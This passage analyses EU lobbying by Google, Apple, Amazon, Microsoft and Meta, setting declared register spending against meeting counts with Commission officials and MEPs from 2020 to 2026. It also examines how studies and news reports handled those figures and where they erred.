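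Later declarations support the same conclusion. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), a study for Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used register data from June 2021. The table compares its figures with those from September 2020, using the lower end of each range.

| Company | Declared spending, September 2020 | Declared spending, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | €8 million (for 2018) | €5.75 million |
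| Microsoft | €5 million | €5.25 million |
| Facebook | €4.25 million | €5.5 million |
| Apple | €2 million | €3.5 million |
| Amazon | €1.75 million | €2.75 million |
| Total | €21 million | €22.75 million |

If the companies had spent €19 million in six months, their declarations for all of 2020 should have totaled about €38 million. The June 2021 total is about 20% above €19 million. That is still a substantial increase, and most of it came from Apple, Facebook and Amazon.

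The New York Times does not seem to have published a correction. When TI EU released its study, EUobserver's *'Big Five' tech giants spent €19m lobbying EU in 2020* made a milder version of the mistake by assigning the money to the whole of 2020. TI EU's chart may have contributed to this, since its last column is labelled 2020. The €6.8 million for 2014 is also doubtful, because it appears to include the same outdated figure for Google as TI EU's 2017 table. The correct total would be about €9 million.

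Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook declined to comment for the article. Casper Klynge, who ran Microsoft's European government affairs, said the company sought to be a "constructive and transparent partner to European policymakers". Paul Hofheinz, co-founder of the Lisbon Council, a Brussels research group that takes money from Google, rejected the suggestion that donors shape its work, writing, "Our views are independent. Period."

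Satariano and Stevis-Gridneff also wrote that the industry had "few major successes" to show for its lobbying. The EU had passed privacy and copyright laws that the companies opposed, and Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook had all faced antitrust investigations or penalties. A leaked Google plan to weaken the coming legislation had backfired, leading the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to apologise to Breton.

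Still, a company that loses the vote on a law can have softened the text beforehand, and it can also gain from delay. The New Statesman cites the EU's proposed ePrivacy rules, which had been stuck for four years. In leaked documents, Amazon boasted of helping to create friction over the rules between Parliament and the member states. The German MEP Tiemo Wölken told the New York Times that he had saved a proposal to explore a ban on targeted advertising by a single vote.

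### The €97 million of August 2021

Six months after TI EU's study, Bank and colleagues reported that the digital industry spent more than €97 million a year on lobbying the EU. This is about five times TI EU's total because it covers far more organisations. The researchers searched the register for companies and business associations with an interest in the digital economy, then added members of the main technology associations. This gave them 612 organisations, including hardware makers, software makers and telecoms operators. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon accounted for €22.75 million, less than a quarter of this spending.

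The €97 million doesn't include spending by all 612 organisations. Bank and colleagues left out the spending of 69 companies that mainly worked in other sectors, such as Bayer and Bosch. Another 84 organisations had no register entry, and 18 had an entry without a spending figure. If these groups don't overlap, the money came from about 440 organisations. The study's summary and the press nevertheless attributed it to all 612.

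The name "Big Tech" adds to the confusion. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* uses it in its headline for the whole industry, although most readers would take it to mean the five giants. Three quarters of the companies in the study spent less than €200,000 each. The companies also had different aims. Telecoms operators had often opposed Google over net neutrality, for example, but the €97 million includes both sides' budgets. The total is a reasonable estimate of spending on digital lobbying, but a poor measure of how much was spent in support of any one position.

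### How the Commission and the companies responded

Neither the Commission nor the companies seem to have responded publicly to TI EU's February study, though they did respond to similar criticism from other groups shortly before and after it.

In November 2020 ALTER-EU, a coalition of lobbying watchdogs, wrote to Commissioners Vestager and Breton about what it called aggressive and opaque lobbying by Google and other digital companies. It asked them to avoid lobbyists who hid their ties to technology companies and to balance business voices with civil society. Prabhat Agarwal, the head of the Commission's e-commerce and platforms unit, sent a sympathetic reply, *Privileged and unbalanced access by Big Tech lobby* (Agarwal 2020). He wrote that his side was also concerned about "increasingly sophisticated and aggressive tactics", though he said they came from "the whole spectrum" of interests.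 In response to the request for balance, he pointed out that the Commission had recently held a roundtable on the two laws exclusively for civil society.

Chloé Berthélémy of the digital rights group EDRi gave the New Statesman a less flattering account of what was probably the same event. She said Breton's cabinet had sent a hurried invitation after the Google leak, a week before the proposals were due and too late for the discussion to affect the text.

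The Commission responded less warmly in August 2021, when Reuters asked it about the €97 million study, which had also found that three quarters of some 270 meetings on the two laws were with industry. A spokesperson said the Commission was "open to meeting anyone who wishes to speak to us" and would not control who requested meetings or how often, according to DW's *Big Tech tops EU lobbying spending* (2021). Google and Huawei replied that they submitted their data to the register. Microsoft again called itself a constructive and transparent partner, while Facebook, Apple and Amazon did not immediately respond, according to Bateman's *Big tech firms Google, Facebook and Microsoft are the biggest spenders*.

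The spokesperson talked about who asks for meetings, but TI EU's recommendation was about whom officials choose to meet. A Commissioner can turn down a company's tenth request or invite an NGO that hasn't asked.

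## The first von der Leyen term and the wider disclosure after it

In July 2022, about halfway through von der Leyen's first term, Kergueno counted 14,397 meetings between lobbyists and senior Commission officials since December 2019. Juncker's Commission had held 27,090 in its whole term. The monthly average was about 460 under von der Leyen and 450 under Juncker, so on TI EU's figures the volume of high-level lobbying had hardly changed.

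The article appeared in the week of the Uber Files, an investigation in which The Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists revealed that Uber had arranged meetings with politicians through a former Commissioner whom the Commission's rules barred from helping. Contacts like these may never appear on the published lists, and Kergueno stressed that he could count only the meetings listed there.

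Thierry Breton, who shared responsibility for the new platform laws, had hosted 955 meetings, more than any other official. BusinessEurope had the most meetings of any lobbyist, with 129, followed by the European Trade Union Confederation with 110 and WWF with 85. Kergueno ranked the companies in a chart but commented only on what had changed since the Juncker Commission. A financial institution and an energy company had entered the top ten, and every telecoms company except Vodafone had dropped out.

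WWF's third place still means that no technology company can have had more than 85 meetings in those 31 months, or about 2.7 a month. Google had averaged 3.5 a month under Juncker.

TI EU does not seem to have published a ranking of technology companies for the full 2019 to 2024 term. The nearest figures, from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, cover 2014 to early 2025. Soler's *Big tech, banking, energy* reports 467 meetings for BusinessEurope, 381 for Google, 318 for Airbus and 235 for Meta. Subtracting TI EU's totals for the Juncker years leaves about 169 for Google and 126 for Meta. These estimates are rough because they mix two databases and include the first months of von der Leyen's second term. They put Google at about 2.7 meetings a month, roughly a quarter below its rate under Juncker, while Meta's rate rose by about a tenth. Google seems to have had less access to senior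 officials in the years when the EU wrote its main platform laws.

### Conflicting totals for the first term

The German news service Table.Briefings reported in *Commission* (2024) that Commissioners and their cabinets met lobbyists 15,692 times between 2019 and 2024, 19% less often than under Juncker.

This total cannot be in the same unit as TI EU's. Table.Briefings left out Directors-General, but they attended only 1,767 of the 14,397 meetings in Kergueno's count up to July 2022, which leaves at least 12,630 without them. If Table.Briefings had counted in the same way, Commissioners and cabinets would have had only about 3,000 more meetings in the remaining 28 months, a drop of almost three quarters in their monthly rate. More likely, Table.Briefings counted each meeting once, however many organisations attended, whereas TI EU counts it once for each organisation.

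The NGO figures from the same comparison don't fit the total of 15,692. The news site Brussels Signal reported that Table.Briefings, using Integrity Watch EU data, counted 2,747 meetings with NGOs, or 22.2% of all meetings. That implies about 12,400 meetings in the full term, fewer than TI EU had counted by the middle of it, and the difference is unexplained.

TI EU's figures neither confirm nor rule out a 19% fall. Kergueno wrote in 2026 that the first term had fewer than 27,523 meetings, which is consistent with anything from a steep drop to a tiny increase. If meetings did become rarer, either most of the drop must have come after July 2022 or group meetings must have become larger. During the pandemic, for example, officials could have put more organisations on one video call, which would have raised TI EU's count without adding meetings.

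NGOs' share of lobby meetings rose from 15.9% under Juncker to 22.2% in von der Leyen's first term, while the share of companies and business associations fell from 67.5% to 62%. NGOs had only about 200 more meetings than before, while companies and associations together had about 3,100 fewer. About four fifths of the rise in the NGO share came from the drop in everyone else's meetings. Brussels Signal nevertheless presented the change as a large gain in contact for NGOs and noted that WWF had more meetings than Meta.

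### The December 2024 rule

In December 2024 the Commission extended the transparency duties of Commissioners, cabinets and Directors-General to all its managers, and it now also publishes minutes of their meetings. By Soler's figures, this raised the number of officials covered from 400 to around 1,500, which is consistent with Kergueno's estimate of 1,100 more.

TI EU had campaigned for this for years. In 2016 Timmermans refused to extend the duty to all staff because of the paperwork. The new rule partly reverses that decision but still excludes officials who are not managers. It is the most practical response the Commission has given to TI EU's work. Kergueno wrote in April 2025 that the change followed "long-standing advocacy" by TI EU and its partners, and a year later he credited their "pressure". This is TI EU's own account of its influence. The European Court of Auditors had criticised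 the same gap, and other groups had also lobbied for the change.

Kergueno counted 5,813 meetings in the new term up to early April 2025, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous term. If Commissioners, cabinets and Directors-General held as many meetings as before, the newly covered managers accounted for about 3,600 of the new total, or 62%. The earlier records did not include such meetings, and Kergueno wrote that TI EU's previous analyses had covered only "the tip of the iceberg".

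By 27 April 2026 the total had reached 27,523, according to Kergueno. In less than 17 months, the second von der Leyen Commission had published more meetings than the first did in five years. Five hundred organisations, about 3% of those on the register, accounted for 47% of the meetings. Of the 100 organisations with the most meetings, 84 represented corporate interests.

These totals are much higher than the older ones, mostly because more meetings are now disclosed. Google's total, for example, would have risen after December 2024 even if the company had kept meeting exactly the same people. A fair comparison would have to leave out the officials newly covered by the disclosure rules, which TI EU's articles do not do.

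The topics are no longer comparable either. TI EU based its 2018 and 2021 counts of digital lobbying on the Commission's portfolios, but the Commission abolished its labels for meeting topics in 2024. For the April 2025 article, Kergueno searched for meetings whose stated subject mentioned digital issues and found 492, or 8.5% of the total. The drop from nearly 20% in the 2021 study is weak evidence of a change in interest in digital policy, since a search by subject misses a technology company's meeting if the official described it only as an introductory exchange.

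### Whether NGOs lost access

NGOs had 16% of meetings in both the 2025 and the 2026 count, compared with 22% in the first term. In the 2025 count, companies had nearly 37% and business associations almost 30%, according to Trindade Pereira's *Who has the Commission had meetings with*. The lower NGO share isn't good evidence on its own of a sharp loss for NGOs, because the later lists also cover managers, who may always have met more companies than Commissioners did.

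Cabinets provide a better test because they published their meetings both before and after the rule changed. Table.Briefings' *Lobby contacts* (2026) examined cabinets again and found that American companies were prominent among their visitors. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026) reports that companies had 40% of cabinet meetings in 2025, associations 29% and NGOs 16%, down from 22% in the first term. The new rule cannot explain the fall in the NGO share. However, the comparison is between one year and a five-year term, and the early part of a term may be unusual. In von der Leyen's first 100 days, in 2019 and 2020, the NGO share was 27%, well above the average for that term.

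Verstl (2026), in *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker*, reports that Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), writing about the EU's sustainability rules in *By invitation only*, accused the Commission of favouring large companies and American interests, and that the Commission disputed the criticism. A year earlier, the Commission had said of its approach, "We speak with everyone – workers, businesses, and citizens". Neither that statement nor its 2021 reply to Reuters addresses how often each group gets a meeting.

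### Spending since 2021

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl are again the main source for technology companies' recent lobbying spending. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* reports that their total for the whole digital industry rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025.

Part of the latest increase comes from wider registration. The number of digital organisations on the register grew from 565 in 2023 to 733 in 2025, according to Bursa's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*. Some of the added organisations were AI companies new to Brussels, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Others registered because of the December 2024 rule and may well have lobbied before registering. The number of organisations rose by 30% and their total spending by 34%, so average spending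 per organisation rose only slightly, from €200,000 to €206,000.

Growth among the largest spenders is harder to attribute to wider disclosure. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* puts the top ten's spending at €49 million, up from €40 million two years earlier. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) covers only organisations that declare at least €1 million. The number of technology companies and associations meeting that threshold has not grown since 2020, but their combined spending has risen by 58%, to €73 million. LobbyControl judged 16 declarations in its wider dataset implausibly high and excluded them from the totals.

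The five companies that TI EU studied in 2021 account for most of that increase. The table shows their spending, at the lower end of each range, alongside two recent counts of their meetings.

| Company | Declared spending, September 2020 | Declared spending, 2026 | Commission meetings, January to June 2025 | Commission and Parliament meetings since June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | €8 million | €5.5 million | 35 | 302 |
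| Apple | €2 million | €8 million | 29 | 257 |
| Amazon | €1.75 million | €9 million | 43 | 239 |
| Microsoft | €5 million | €7 million | 36 | no more than 257 |
| Meta | €4.25 million | €10 million or more | 27 | no more than 257 |

Together the five declare at least €39.5 million, up from €21 million in 2020. Meta is now in the register's open-ended top band. Of the five, only Google declares less than it did in 2020.

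Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, puts Google's current figure at €4.5 million, but Andersen (2026), in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, gives a range of €5.5 million to €6 million. Both draw on the same Financial Times analysis. Kitson's figure is probably the previous year's, since LobbyControl found that Google had added €1 million in the past year. Either way, Google declares the least of the five.

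### Google's lead in meetings

The last column of the table comes from that Financial Times analysis, published in October 2026. The newspaper matched the Transparency Register to the meeting records of the Commission and Parliament. Google and its subsidiaries had 302 meetings after the June 2024 election, Apple 257 and Amazon 239. Mendes (2026) notes in *Apple among biggest corporate lobbyists in Brussels, per report* that each had more than any individual European company.

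Google's lead seems to depend on including meetings with Parliament. In the first half of 2025, Amazon had the most meetings with the Commission of the five companies, and Microsoft also had more than Google, according to figures from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported by 9to5Mac. (The five companies' totals add up to 170, but the two groups counted 146 meetings, presumably because some included more than one company.) Table.Briefings found that Airbus had more meetings with cabinets than any other company in 2025.

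Parliament's records are also the less reliable half of the data. By April 2026, members had logged 63,518 meetings in under two years, nearly as many as in the whole previous term, because all members must now publish their meetings. About half of the entries contain a typed name instead of a link to the register, according to Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*. Andersen reports that the Financial Times found errors and gaps, checked entries by hand and called its results estimates. Google's lead of 45 over Apple is probably large enough that some mistakes would not change their order. Amazon's rank is less certain, with its 239 meetings placing it 14th among all organisations.

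Even so, Google gets at least as many meetings as rivals that declare far more spending. It had about 55 meetings per million euros of current annual spending, twice as many as Amazon. This fits badly with Freund's 2015 suggestion that money and meetings are strongly linked, at least among companies that can afford a large Brussels office.

One explanation is that meetings take up only part of a lobbying budget. According to LobbyControl, Meta coordinated a campaign called "EU needs AI", with an open letter that claimed to represent European businesses. Such a campaign can cost a lot without appearing in a meeting list. Google also has many issues to discuss. Andersen reports that it had 22 meetings on the Digital Omnibus alone and also talked to officials about cloud services and child safety. Google may also have under-reported its spending, since nobody outside the company can check its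 declaration against its accounts. The figures can't establish whether Google lobbies more efficiently than Amazon, because they don't include what either company got out of its meetings.

The comparison with European companies also depends on how companies are assigned to countries. Kitson cites the Dutch publication Emerce, which found that American companies averaged 5.5 Commission meetings each between 2025 and September 2026, compared with 2.4 for European ones. Excluding American groups that register at a European address lowers the ratio from 2.3 to 1.6. Google, for instance, gives Ireland as its base, so anyone sorting the register by country will count it as Irish.

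### Access and impact

WWF had 431 meetings in the Financial Times analysis, more than any other organisation, according to iMagazine's *Apple jednym z największych korporacyjnych lobbystów w Brukseli* (2026). Transport & Environment, another environmental group, had 410. Yet Andersen reports that environmental groups struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy over the same period. Although these two NGOs ranked high, more than 63% of meetings with registered organisations were with companies and business associations.

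TI EU cautioned that "access does not equal legislative impact". Kergueno added that unbalanced access "could lead to policy capture", where officials serve only certain interests. The counts can support that claim about risk, but showing that a company changed a law requires other evidence, such as a comparison of its demands with the law's text.

LobbyControl says the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal closely follows the main demands of big technology companies and their associations. The Commission had consulted 138 participants in five workshops, of whom 114 came from companies and only nine from civil society organisations. Workshops of that size are not bilateral meetings, so TI EU's totals may not include them. Meta still complained that the proposal "falls significantly short", though a company in the middle of a negotiation would probably say so in any case.

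Some influence does not appear in the register or the meeting lists. According to LobbyControl, von der Leyen intervened in March 2026 to postpone a €1 billion fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. If that account is right, the threat of a trade dispute helped Google more in that case than any of its published meetings.
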